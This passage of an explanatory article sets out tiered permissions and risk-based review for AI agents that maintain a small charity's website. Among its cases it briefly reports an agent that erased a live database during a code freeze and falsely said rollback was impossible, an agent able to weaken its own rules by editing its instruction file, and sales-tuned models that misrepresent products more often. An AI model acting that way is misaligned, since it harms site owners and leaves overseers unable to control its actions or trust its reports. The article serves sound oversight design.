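# Tiered permissions for AI agents that maintain software

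## What are tiered permissions for a software-maintaining agent?

Tiered permissions divide the upkeep of a website or other software between people and an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a publishing system. The organisation sorts the work into tiers according to how much harm a mistake could do. Each tier has its own rule on who may do the work and what access the work needs. In a simple version, the agent publishes text edits and makes small code changes by itself, while people handle payments, refunds, databases and personal data.

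Owners of ordinary websites now have to make this division because products they already use give agents access. WordPress.com, a commercial host for WordPress sites, gave agents read-only access in October 2025. Since 20 March 2026 it has also let them create, edit and delete content, according to PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site* (2026). At launch, a person had to approve every step, The Next Web reported in *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). The agent also had to respect the site's existing roles and permissions, according to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*. Owners who connect a site through Anthropic's *WordPress* add-on for its Claude models can choose whether the agent asks before every change or goes ahead on its own.

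Companies are also offering agents for a wider range of work. By October 2026, WordPress.com's own agent also handled custom themes and plugins, the code that controls how a site looks and what it can do, as Burt announced in *WordPress Agent* (2026). A month later, the hosting company WP Engine opened a trial of an assistant that edits content across several sites, as MacAndrew described in *WP Engine launches beta AI layer for WordPress sites* (2026).

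Take an invented charity. It has a website, a ticket shop for its events, a donation form, a database of supporters and one part-time developer. In an ordinary month its staff might ask for eight things:

- correct the opening hours on the website
- change a ticket price
- repair the site's menu, which does not open on phones
- update the date library, a package of other people's code that the site uses to handle dates
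- reword the donation form
- refund a duplicate donation
- add a column to the supporter table in the database
- export a list of supporters

### From request to live site

Changing the opening hours takes the fewest steps. A member of staff logs in to the publishing system, edits the hours and publishes the page, and visitors see the new text immediately. Nobody else has to review the change, although the owner can require a review. Georgetown University's *User Roles* says that on the university's WordPress sites, a contributor can write a page but cannot publish it, and has to notify an editor or site manager to review it.

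Fixing the broken phone menu takes more steps because the fault is in the site's code. The developer keeps that code in a repository, a store that records each saved version of the files. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, describes the usual steps in a guide called *GitHub flow*. The developer first creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main copy of the code untouched, and makes the repair there. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change, shown as a list of differences, that has not yet been accepted. Automatic checks can run on it, such as a test that opens the menu on a simulated phone. A colleague may read the change and comment, and the developer amends it. Then somebody merges it, which means accepting it into the main copy.

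Visitors see the merged repair only once it is released to production, the live system and data that real users depend on. Some organisations release every merged change automatically, and others do it by hand. If the new menu breaks something else, the developer can revert the change, which means undoing the merge. GitHub advises developers to keep each saved step to one complete, isolated change so that they can undo it without losing other work.

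A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. A rule, a model or a person can make the check. The change to the opening hours may not have to pass any gates, while the menu repair may have to pass two: the automatic tests and the colleague's review.

Refunds and exports take effect as soon as someone logs in to the payment provider or the database and makes them. Unless the charity builds one, there is no draft stage or pull request in which a second person could catch an error.

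### How an agent takes part

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command, or sending a new paragraph to the publishing system. The receiving system accepts the action because the agent presents a credential (a password, key or token that grants access). An agent that holds the developer's own credential can do whatever the developer can do, even if its instructions cover only the phone menu.

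GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, is a well-documented example of an agent with less than that. A person gives it a written task, and it studies the repository, plans the work and changes the code in its own temporary environment, where it can also run the tests. GitHub confines it to the repository it is working in and gives it only the secrets, such as keys to other services, that the owner has set aside for agents. It can send its work only to a single branch, never directly to the main copy. Each saved change is signed, names the person who started the task as co-author and links to a log of the session, so the charity could find out months later who had requested it.

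In a publishing system, the user account does the same job as the credential. *Scope AI on WordPress* (Dubey, 2026), a trade blog post for site owners, recommends giving the agent one written job and a user account with limited rights. It says the agent should present a plan first and work on a staging site, a test copy that visitors do not see, and the owner should be able to undo the result. It excludes prices, users, payments and settings from the agent's scope.

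### Three tiers and four powers

The charity has to decide which of four separate powers to grant an agent over each piece of work. Reading means seeing the page, the code or the record. Proposing means preparing a change that has no effect yet, such as a draft or a pull request. Carrying out a change means making it take effect by publishing, merging, releasing or paying. Approving means deciding that a proposed change may go ahead.

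The content tier holds edits to text, images and pages that the agent may publish itself. The code tier holds small code changes that may go live after automatic checks, without a human reviewer. Payments, refunds, databases, personal data and the access rules themselves make up the restricted tier, where the agent may at most prepare work that a person then carries out. The four powers fall differently in each:

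| Tier | Read | Propose | Carry out | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Agent | Agent | Agent | The owner, once, for the whole class of edits |
| Code | Agent | Agent | Agent, once the automatic checks pass | The owner for the class; the checks for each change |
| Restricted | Agent, if at all, and only what the task needs | Agent at most | A person | A person |

The agent approves nothing in any row. Reading needs its own column because an agent with read-only access to the supporter table can still leak its contents.

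Publishing systems have split these powers for years. The WordPress documentation page *Roles and Capabilities* lists dozens of separate rights. A Subscriber can read, a Contributor can write and edit their own posts but not publish them, and an Editor can publish anyone's posts. By default, only administrators can list the site's users or export its content, so the charity could let an agent publish pages without letting it see who holds an account.

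Other rights are bundled together. On a single WordPress site, the Editor role includes permission to add JavaScript, which is program code, to a page. A charity that makes its agent an Editor so that it can correct opening hours also lets it add code to the site without a pull request. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) found a similar problem in the command-line version of GitHub's agent, where a single permission rule covers creating, merging and closing a pull request. If an owner writes that rule so that the agent can propose changes, the rule also permits it to carry them out.

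Three is not a natural number of tiers, and people who draw up such schemes cut the work in different places. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, has five, ordered by effect:

- The agent may observe, for example by reading code, without asking.
- It may also make local changes that it can reverse.
- Reversible changes in a shared place, such as a draft pull request, call for a notice to people.
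- Effects on the outside world, such as sending email or releasing software, need a person's approval of that exact action.
- Destructive acts need two people or an emergency procedure.

Turk, in *AI Agent Permissions*, describes a small software team that sorts individual commands into allow, ask and deny. Claude wrote the post from the team's own settings, so it is useful mainly as an illustration. The team's agents can edit files and run tests freely, must ask before opening or merging a pull request, and may never push code directly to the main branch or release it.

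The content and code tiers give an agent more freedom than these schemes do. The schemes from Turk's team and the Austin slides do not let an agent release anything on its own authority. GitHub stops its Copilot cloud agent at an earlier step. The agent cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a person must. In the terms used here, GitHub lets its agent only read and propose, however small the code change. A charity that adopts the code tier grants its agent one more power, and it needs a reason to think the automatic checks can replace a human reviewer.

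### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design rules for shared computers, and two of those rules underlie every tier. Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, as with a bank safe-deposit box, so that different people can hold the keys and no single mistake or deception is enough to open it. The paper's glossary also distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, and the four powers build on that distinction.

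In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. Businesses guard against both through separation of duty, a bookkeeping practice that splits an operation into parts and gives them to different people. For example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher and another issues the cheque. The same clerk may do either job on different days, but never both for the same voucher. The argument drew enough attention that specialists met that October to work out what it meant for computer systems. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the meeting.

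Software teams apply the rule to code. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, describes it as a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. DORA recommends meeting it through review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, rather than through an external approval board. GitHub extends the rule to agents by barring the person who asked Copilot for a pull request from approving it, since otherwise one person could both write code through the agent and approve it. If the charity's repository requires an approving review and its only developer gives the agent its tasks, nobody qualified is left to approve the result. The code tier partly addresses that shortage of reviewers.

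Least privilege and separation of duty both restrict what an agent can do. The part of the scheme that lets an agent proceed without asking has its precedent in IT departments, which have long approved some routine changes in advance. The glossary of ITIL (2011), a handbook of practice for running IT services, defines a "standard change" as one authorised in advance because it is low-risk, fairly common and follows a set procedure, such as a password reset or the provision of standard equipment to a new employee. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's internal guide, adds that something definite must trigger the change and that its steps must be documented and proven. In ServiceNow's *Change types*, documentation for software that companies use to track such work, standard changes need neither a colleague's approval nor the board's. The owner approves a kind of change once instead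 of approving each case. DORA explains that when every change goes through the same approval, reviewers have too little attention left for the ones that need it.

An agent's work fits this precedent only loosely. A password reset has the same steps every time, and ServiceNow expects a standard change to have a proven history of success, but an agent writes each repair from scratch. When the charity approves the code tier in advance, it approves a category of change and a set of checks, without a fixed procedure or, at the start, any history. The approval therefore depends on what counts as "low risk", and a person or a rule has to determine whether each change qualifies before it goes live.

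## What makes one change riskier than another?

To judge whether a change is low-risk, the charity has to ask what would happen if it were wrong. The answer depends on five properties, which can vary independently: whether the charity can put things back as they were (reversibility), how many people, records or systems the error affects (reach), how badly it affects each one (size of loss), how soon somebody notices the error, and whether the harm falls on the charity or somebody else.

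The two errors in each row of this table differ in only one property:

| Property | Less risky | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent deletes an event page, and the publishing system keeps a copy | The agent deletes the same page, and no copy exists |
| Reach | A wrong phone number appears on one event page | The same wrong number appears at the foot of every page |
| Size of loss | Fifty ticket buyers each pay $1 too much | Fifty ticket buyers each pay $100 too much |
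| Time to notice | A faulty donation form takes no money and shows an error message, so a donor phones within the hour | The faulty form takes no money but thanks the donor as usual, and nobody notices until the bookkeeper checks the month's income |
| Who bears the harm | A wrong setting costs the charity $500 | A wrong setting costs one supporter $500 |

The loss is usually bigger when a fault is discovered late, because the donation form keeps losing gifts every day. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the same pattern in factories. A bad part that gets past the receiving dock disrupts assembly. If it reaches the final test, workers may have to take the product apart, and if it reaches the market, it may hurt a customer.

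### When can a change be undone?

A change can have an undo command and still not be reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever made the change must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past changes may meet only the first condition.

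By this standard, even a change to the opening hours is not always reversible. If the agent publishes the wrong hours and a visitor arrives to find the building closed, correcting the page does not undo the wasted trip. The loss is small, though, so the charity can accept the risk.

Restoring a backup can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small sample files and databases. If someone had edited a file after the mistaken change, restoring the saved copy erased the later edits every time. In a database, removing a table that had been added by mistake also removed a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the mistake. Suppose the charity's agent garbles the supporter table on Monday and 30 people sign up on Tuesday. Restoring Monday morning's backup would repair the old records but delete the 30 new ones.

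An agent may also be wrong about what it can undo. UT Austin's slides describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on Replit, a service for building software, erased a live database during a code freeze. The agent reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

### Why a leak cannot be undone

*How We Think About Permissions*, from the maker of the coding agent Amp, argues that Git, a widely used tool for keeping past versions of code, makes the harm from a wrong edit negligible, and that backups cut the damage from database accidents to "near zero". This is a fair argument about records that an agent overwrites or deletes, provided the backups work, but it does not apply to leaks.

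If the agent emails the supporter list to the wrong address, a stranger has a copy of it. The charity has nothing to restore, because the records in its database haven't changed. The stranger may promise to delete the copy, but the charity cannot check whether they did.

The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) made this kind of mistake in August 2023, with no agent involved. It answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that was then published on a public website. A worksheet that staff had overlooked listed the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which fined the force. The file went up at 14:31, and officers raised the alarm at about 16:10. The website hid the file at 16:51 and deleted it at 17:27, by PSNI's account. Six days later the force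 said it was confident that dissident republicans had the data. Officers had noticed the error within two hours, but deleting the file could not retrieve copies that others already had.

Anthropic had a similar experience with code in March 2026, when a packaging error published the source of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company withdrew the package and sent takedown notices, but Trend Micro reported that people had copied the source into thousands of repositories within hours.

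A scheme that ranks actions by what they alter will underrate the risk of reading data. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) order twelve classes of action by reversibility and mark reading "n/a". They explain in a footnote that they exclude data leaks, and they rate data sensitivity separately. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most serious class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Their software also treats sending as irreversible once an agent has read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list.

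### A scale of effects

UT Austin's five levels, which run from observing to irreversible acts, combine several of these properties. The repair to the phone menu passes through the first four:

| Level | The course's examples | At the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a repository, inspect logs | Read the menu's code |
| Local and reversible | Edit a working copy, run tests | Repair the menu in a private copy |
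| Shared and reversible | Open a draft pull request | Propose the repair |
| External and consequential | Send email, publish grades, release software | Release the repair to visitors |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Delete a column of the supporter table |

A change is riskier the further its effects spread beyond the agent's own workspace and the harder they are to undo. The course's principle is that "the boundary follows impact, not implementation difficulty". A one-word command can delete a table, while a long, difficult repair may affect nobody until it is released. The number of lines changed is therefore only an indirect guide to risk.

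The scale gives less weight to the size of the loss. It puts correcting the opening hours and emailing every supporter at the same level because both are external effects. The charity's content tier is looser because most errors in page text do little harm and are easy to correct. Exporting the supporter list is also hard to place on the scale. The agent only reads data, which is the lowest level, but if the copy leaves the charity, the effect belongs at the highest.

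Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might not take much time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents and found that only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data.

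### When does a human review pay for itself?

A review costs something every time, but it saves money only when the change is harmful and the reviewer catches the problem. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, L the total loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the average loss per change is p × L. With one, the average loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the charity also pays c. The review pays for itself when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

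**p × d × L > c**

Suppose one change in 200 is harmful (p = 0.5%), the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones (d = 50%), and a review takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, which costs $15. The break-even loss is $15 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5), or $6,000. If a wrong opening time might cost the charity $200, a review would prevent only 50 cents of loss on average, so it isn't worth $15. A review is worth doing when a fault could stop ticket sales for a big event and lose $20,000, because it would prevent an average loss of $50.

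If the reviewer is tired and catches only one harmful change in ten, the break-even loss rises to $30,000. Reviewing the ticket shop change now costs $15 and prevents $10 of loss, so it no longer pays. The change is as risky as before, with an average loss of $100, so the charity needs a better review or some other safeguard.

The value of d also depends on what the reviewer can see. A manager at PSNI checked the spreadsheet before its release and confirmed that the figures on the visible sheet were accurate and relevant, but missed the sheet with the names. Measured catch rates are therefore a better basis for the sum than the existence of a review step.

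The formula extends a rule for factories proposed by W. Edwards Deming, a writer on quality control. Under his rule, a firm should inspect every part if p is greater than c ÷ L and none if p is smaller. The rule leaves out d because Deming assumed, in effect, that inspection finds every defect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats his example of a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would save money only if more than 1 circuit in 100 were defective. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, so the firm wasted nearly $18 on every television by testing them all.

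### What the formula leaves out

Averages are a poor guide to losses that the charity could not survive. If a change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500,000, enough to close the charity, the average loss is only $5, so a $15 review would cost more than it saves on average. A large company that runs thousands of such risks can cover the occasional loss with what it saves on reviews. The charity would not survive its first such loss, so it has reason to pay for safeguards even when they cost more than the average loss they prevent.

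The formula also goes wrong if L counts only the charity's own bills and leaves out supporters' losses when their data leaks. The regulator set PSNI's fine at £5.6 million, then cut it to £750,000 under its policy for public bodies, or about £79 for each person exposed. One of those people reported spending more than £1,000 on cameras and lighting at home. Another took a pay cut to leave the police. An organisation that treated the fine as the whole loss would have spent far too little on prevention, and the people who bore the rest of the loss had no say in that decision.

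The hardest number to estimate is p, because it may be above zero even after 50 agent changes without an incident. Baudin estimates failure rates for suppliers with perfect records using a formula from the mathematician Laplace. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n clean results in a row, the chance that the next one fails is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 50 clean changes, the chance is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%. The break-even loss then falls from $6,000 to $1,560, so the charity should review more while the agent is new. It would need 198 clean changes to bring its estimate down to 0.5%.

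Even a long record helps only if the defect rate, p, is stable. Deming's rule requires this stability, and firms that stop inspecting still have to take samples to confirm it. Hsu and colleagues treat a change of model as grounds for cancelling earlier evidence about an agent if the new model could alter the tested behaviour.

### Should a more capable agent get more freedom?

Sarkissian (2026), in *Removing humans from the loop has become a status symbol*, argues that a model's confidence should not affect how much freedom an agent gets. Sarkissian's company, Lago, which makes billing software, decides this by the task's ambiguity, impact and reversibility. An agent has plenty of room to correct a typing error in the documentation and much less to change how the software handles tax.

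Ambiguity matters because a change can be harmful even when the code works. One of Lago's tickets described a fault in a fixed charge. It gave clear steps to reproduce the fault, and the fix seemed obvious. But the charge had diverged from the product add-on it came from, and nobody had decided what should happen in that case. The agent stopped and reported the problem instead of writing a patch. In another run, an agent found two live pieces of code that gave different results and confidently declared one of them obsolete. Lago now makes its agents stop when they find this kind of disagreement. In the formula, ambiguity raises p and probably lowers d, since a reviewer cannot easily spot a wrong answer before anyone has settled the right one.

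The reply is that skill changes p, which is part of the calculation. If a better agent cuts harmful changes from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, the break-even loss rises from $6,000 to $60,000, and many reviews stop being worthwhile. Factories use the same reasoning when they accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection. There is some support for it in data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these figures are about finishing tasks, and a success rate doesn't measure how much harm the failures did.

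Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different quantities. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, separates the factors that make an error more likely from those that make it worse. Skill affects how likely an error is, but it cannot make a leak reversible or move the harm from supporters to the charity. An agent's confidence is weaker evidence than its skill, because it is only the agent's own estimate of p, which Lago's example shows can be wrong.

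IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, applies the distinction. Dayos scored each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and does not work on the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it may reconsider some of these exclusions as safeguards improve and prove effective in real use.

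In practice, the charity would struggle to prove that p is low enough. Suppose a leaked supporter list would cost $200,000, including the harm to supporters, and a reviewer catches half of all errors. Skipping a $15 review would then make sense only if fewer than about 1 export in 6,700 went wrong. By Laplace's formula, the charity would need more than 6,600 clean exports to justify that belief, which would take over 500 years at one a month. The vendor may have more data, but Hsu and colleagues do not accept a vendor's claims as sufficient on their own, because each organisation's settings change what the agent can reach. The charity can more easily build up a useful record for small edits and repairs, because the agent may make hundreds of them a year and a mistake along the way costs little.

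## Can an agent publish content edits on its own?

Some companies already sell agents that publish content edits on their own. Scylla Group, which builds and maintains websites, introduced one named devGary in June 2026. According to the company's *Meet devGary* (2026), staff write their requests as tickets in Linear, a task-tracking program, and tag the ones meant for devGary. Two agents then handle each ticket in turn.

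The first agent reads the ticket and its comments, then decides whether devGary can act on the request, whether it concerns content or code, and whether it gives enough detail. If the ticket is unclear, the agent posts a question. The second agent makes the change. For content, it changes text or swaps images in the publishing system, Umbraco, and publishes the page. For code, it opens a pull request, which people review and merge. The agent then posts a summary on the ticket, where staff can reply with corrections.

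In Scylla's example, a marketing manager needs three new images and a wording change minutes before a campaign starts. The edits are live three minutes after the request. The ticket also includes a request to remove a menu item, which devGary leaves for a person because it looks destructive.

The sorting depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, so a fixed rule limits the damage. The second agent reaches Umbraco through an MCP server, a program that offers a system's functions to agents as a list of named operations. Scylla permits only reading, changing a page's fields or blocks, and publishing or unpublishing the page. Umbraco's own server for developers has more than 330 operations, by Umbraco's count. Umbraco's *Available Tools* lists some that delete pages, empty the recycle bin, rewrite scripts and alter members' records. Even that server leaves out creating users, resetting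 passwords and changing which permission groups a user belongs to, according to Umbraco's *Excluded Tools*.

Scylla's rule has a gap because it restricts operations, not fields. Umbraco lists the operation for updating a page without separating headlines from prices. If both are fields on the same page, an agent that is allowed to correct the headline can also change the price, and the only safeguard is the sorting agent's judgement.

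Scylla Group sells devGary as a managed service and reports no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often it missorts a ticket or publishes a mistake. Umbraco is more cautious about its own product and warns developers in *CMS Developer MCP Server* never to connect that server to a live site, even with limited permissions. The operations Scylla names match those on this server, though Scylla doesn't say which server devGary uses.

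Six weeks after the launch, Scylla Group's *Umbraco MCP Setup* (2026) described a stricter arrangement. The agent works on a staging copy, and a person reviews and publishes every change. Permissions for deletion, supporter data and site configuration stay off until a task needs them. The post does not mention devGary, so it is unclear whether Scylla changed its mind or offers both.

### What can the charity take back?

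Scylla argues that content is a good place to start because it is easy to roll back. Umbraco, for example, can restore an earlier version of a page. According to *WordPress MCP tools*, documentation for the hosting service WordPress VIP, an agent's new posts are drafts unless the agent explicitly publishes them, and deleted posts can be recovered from the trash.

But these protections have gaps. An agent on WordPress VIP can still publish through an update, which takes effect immediately. On the website builder Wix, only some content collections have a draft stage, and edits to the others go straight to the live site, according to its *CMS Draft & Publish Workflow*. Rolling back a whole site can also erase later work, just as restoring an old backup of the supporter table would. In an example from dri.es' *How AI could reshape CMS platforms*, undoing an AI's poor Spanish translations wipes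 out days of edits to the English pages.

Scylla calls unpublishing the most destructive thing devGary can do, and points out that it is reversible. But republishing a page may not recover the income the charity lost while it was down. If the agent unpublishes the donation page on the last weekend of an appeal, republishing it on Monday won't bring back the donors who gave up. Similarly, if the agent publishes a wrong date, the charity can't recall a newsletter that quoted it, or the copies of the page that other sites and search engines made.

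Even a draft may not be private. In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility uploaded its economic forecast to its WordPress site before the government's Budget. The file was supposed to stay hidden, but a plug-in gave it a web address that outsiders could guess from previous years' files, as The Stack reported. People downloaded it at least 24,701 times in the hour before the Budget speech, according to PQ Magazine's *One big leak*. A first review had counted 43 downloads. NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a report by Britain's cybersecurity agency, attributed the leak to how the office had set up WordPress and found no evidence that anyone had pressed the publish button too early.

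### How reliable are an agent's edits?

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models by having them make a change and then reverse it. One task was to split a set of accounts into a file for each type of expense and then merge the files again. A perfect model would reproduce the original. The three strongest models had corrupted between 3% and 6% of the content after two edits, and an average of 25% after 20.

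This was a much harder test than correcting opening hours. The models had to rework whole documents of several pages, surrounded by irrelevant material, and in the main test they had to write each document out again in full. Stronger models have also come out since. But the kind of error still matters for a website, because the mistakes were few but severe, such as a wrong quantity in an otherwise normal recipe, and someone skimming the page would probably miss them.

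Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files, and the tools did not help. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, found that agents made plausible local changes while damaging headings, formulas or protected reference text elsewhere in the file. Both results favour giving the agent a narrow operation instead of a whole page to rewrite. An agent that can write only to the opening-hours field cannot damage the rest of the page.

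### Which text edits belong in another tier?

An edit can consist entirely of words and still fail the tests for low risk. Six cases show where the five properties move it out of the content tier:

| Edit | What could go wrong | Deciding property | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket price | The shop sells 300 tickets at $5 instead of $50 and loses $13,500 | Size of loss | Restricted tier |
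| The refund policy | The page promises refunds that the charity never agreed to, and staff find out when buyers claim them months later | Time to notice | Restricted tier |
| Medical or legal wording | A menu for a fundraising dinner leaves out a nut warning, and a guest falls ill | Who bears the harm | Restricted tier |
| A page with an embedded script | The script copies what donors type and sends it to a stranger | Reversibility | Code tier, or restricted if the page collects personal or payment details |
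| A text file that other agents read as instructions | Every later agent session follows the same bad instruction | Reach | Restricted tier |
| A settings file | One wrong value takes down the whole site | Reach | Code tier, or restricted if it controls payments or access |

Prices, policies and warnings are risky to edit because people act on them. Intercom, which makes customer service software, has had a one-line text change that was misleading. Bulk editing makes the problem worse. Scylla Group suggests using its stricter arrangement to apply revised legal language across a site in one pass. This would spread a wrong clause just as fast as a correct one, so the person who publishes the change has to read it carefully.

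Scripts, instruction files and settings are risky because software acts on them. Instruction files are the easiest to mistake for ordinary text, because they are often a page of plain English describing the project and how to work on it. A coding agent reads this file at the start of each session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested what happens when the file points to the wrong folder. Agents that followed the wrong path usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the assigned code. None of them corrected the file or recommended correcting it, so the next session would start with the same wrong path. Their task did not include maintaining the file, but a real maintenance request often wouldn't either.

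If the instruction file also contains the agent's limits, such as "never change prices", an agent that can edit the file can weaken its own rules. The charity should therefore treat the file as one of the access rules and let the agent propose changes to it but not make them.

Ordinary web pages can contain instructions for agents too. Umbraco's page about its developer server, for example, ends with instructions for AI agents on how to send questions to the documentation service along with the user's goal. These look harmless, but an agent that edits the charity's pages could add text that affects other people's agents.

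### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, once treated a kind of content as safer than code, with severe results. Its customers install Falcon, a program that watches their computers for attacks. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of Falcon and released them first to its own staff, then to early adopters. Other customers could stay one or two versions behind.

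CrowdStrike used a faster route for content updates, which described suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these updates as configuration data, "not code". An automatic validator checked them before release. Adam Meyers, the company's senior vice president, told Congress that it sent out 10 to 12 updates a day and distributed them to all customers in one session (House Homeland Security Committee, *ICYMI*, 2024).

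CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. The definition of one type of content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, an update required a specific value there. The validator checked the update as if the program supplied all 21 values, and let it through. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

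The crash disabled 8.5 million computers, Computer Weekly reported. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. Repairs were manual at first, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to come back online.

CrowdStrike said it released the new updates partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked, but none of the four had tested the last field. A clean record is good evidence only about similar changes, so the charity can't learn much about other kinds of edits from 50 successful edits to opening hours.

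CrowdStrike then fixed the mismatch, added the missing checks and began testing every content update individually. It now releases content to progressively larger groups of computers and watches for problems before expanding further. Customers can choose when and where they receive it. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Meyers told Congress, as The Record reported. By the following summer, customers could also lock their computers to a particular content version, and the program could detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

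Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, made similar changes after two outages in late 2025. One involved a data file and the other a setting that switches a function on or off. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually, as it does software. If a system cannot read a new file, it keeps using the previous one.

A wrong sentence on the charity's website could not crash millions of computers, but the comparison gives the charity a better way to sort its edits, by whether people or software will read the text. Suppose an event page gives the date both in a paragraph and in a field that the ticket shop uses to close sales. A mistake in the paragraph confuses visitors, but a mistake in the field can stop sales a month early. The field therefore needs the same tests as code, even though staff fill it in on the same screen as the paragraph.

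### Should a website change itself?

Some developers want agents to look for improvements themselves instead of waiting for a ticket, as devGary does. In *Why Your Website Should Never Stop Changing*, Burgy argues that websites become outdated because nobody has time to maintain them. Agents could repair broken links, compress large images and add missing descriptions for blind visitors. Burgy, who runs the publishing software company Strapi and co-founded Fimo, a product for self-changing websites, considers a site that never changes the greater risk.

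If the charity moves its office and leaves the old address online, visitors go to the wrong place, just as they would if an agent had entered the wrong address. A review that delays a correction for two weeks can do more harm than the error it was meant to catch.

Burgy also found that people hesitated to hand over a whole site, because different people care about different parts. A developer may see a dark colour scheme as a minor setting, while the designer sees it as part of the brand. Burgy favours setting each agent's freedom by task and person, and expanding it after people have checked the agent's work. The article gives no error rates, though, and Fimo has a commercial interest in the answer.

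Fimo has a deadline after which the agent proceeds if nobody has responded. That makes sense for compressing images, but it would be a bad rule for changes to the refund policy, because the charity's part-time developer may just be on holiday.

The case against letting an agent publish its own edits is stronger when it keeps rewriting text to increase sales or donations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models on sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, and on the customers' comments. One model's pitches then beat those of its untrained version 55.9% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. For another model, the share rose from 0.91% to 1.27% with almost no gain in sales. These are small increases in an artificial setting, and a website agent may not be trained this way.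 Still, donations can rise because an appeal is clearer or because it is exaggerated, so somebody has to check the claims separately.

### Safeguards for a small site

The most useful safeguard for the charity is protected fields, which people can edit but the agent cannot. Prices, refund terms, bank details and safety warnings should each have their own field, and any page that shows them should take them from that field. Listing the fields the agent may change is safer than listing those it may not, because new fields are then protected by default.

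Umbraco's general update operation doesn't provide this, but Whittaker's *The Agent-Ready CMS* describes how developers can build their own operations on top of Umbraco's. The charity's developer could write one that changes only the opening hours, and give the agent no access to the general one. An agent could still type a price into an ordinary paragraph, so a simple automatic check should hold any edit that adds or changes a currency amount, a link or a script.

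Previews help with edits that a person needs to see, such as new wording on the donation form. Umbraco withholds its preview functions from agents, so staff would have to open the preview themselves or look at a staging copy. They should also see the old and new text side by side, since a page can look fine even when one number is wrong.

The charity should limit how many pages the agent can publish at once. Umbraco has separate operations for publishing a single page and for publishing a page with all the pages beneath it, and the agent needs only the first. If publishing a news item automatically emails supporters, the charity should turn that off for the agent's posts and have a person send the email.

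Three of the eight requests in the charity's ordinary month look like content edits: the opening hours, the ticket price and the donation form. With these safeguards, the agent can publish the opening hours on its own. It can draft new wording for the donation form, but a person should publish it, and the ticket price stays in the restricted tier. A request that combines all three needs to be split before the agent starts.

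## How can code changes be sorted by risk automatically?

The charity can limit content edits to a short list of fields, but a code change can alter any part of the site. Before the agent merges small changes by itself, an automatic rule has to pick out the ones a person should review. The rule may send a harmless change to the developer, which wastes about $15 of review time. It may also label a risky change low-risk, an error called a false low, and then nobody reviews the change before it reaches visitors.

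Companies sort changes by the files they touch, by their size, by a risk score from a trained model, or by having a language model read them. Most combine several methods because each misses different risks.

### File paths and code owner rules

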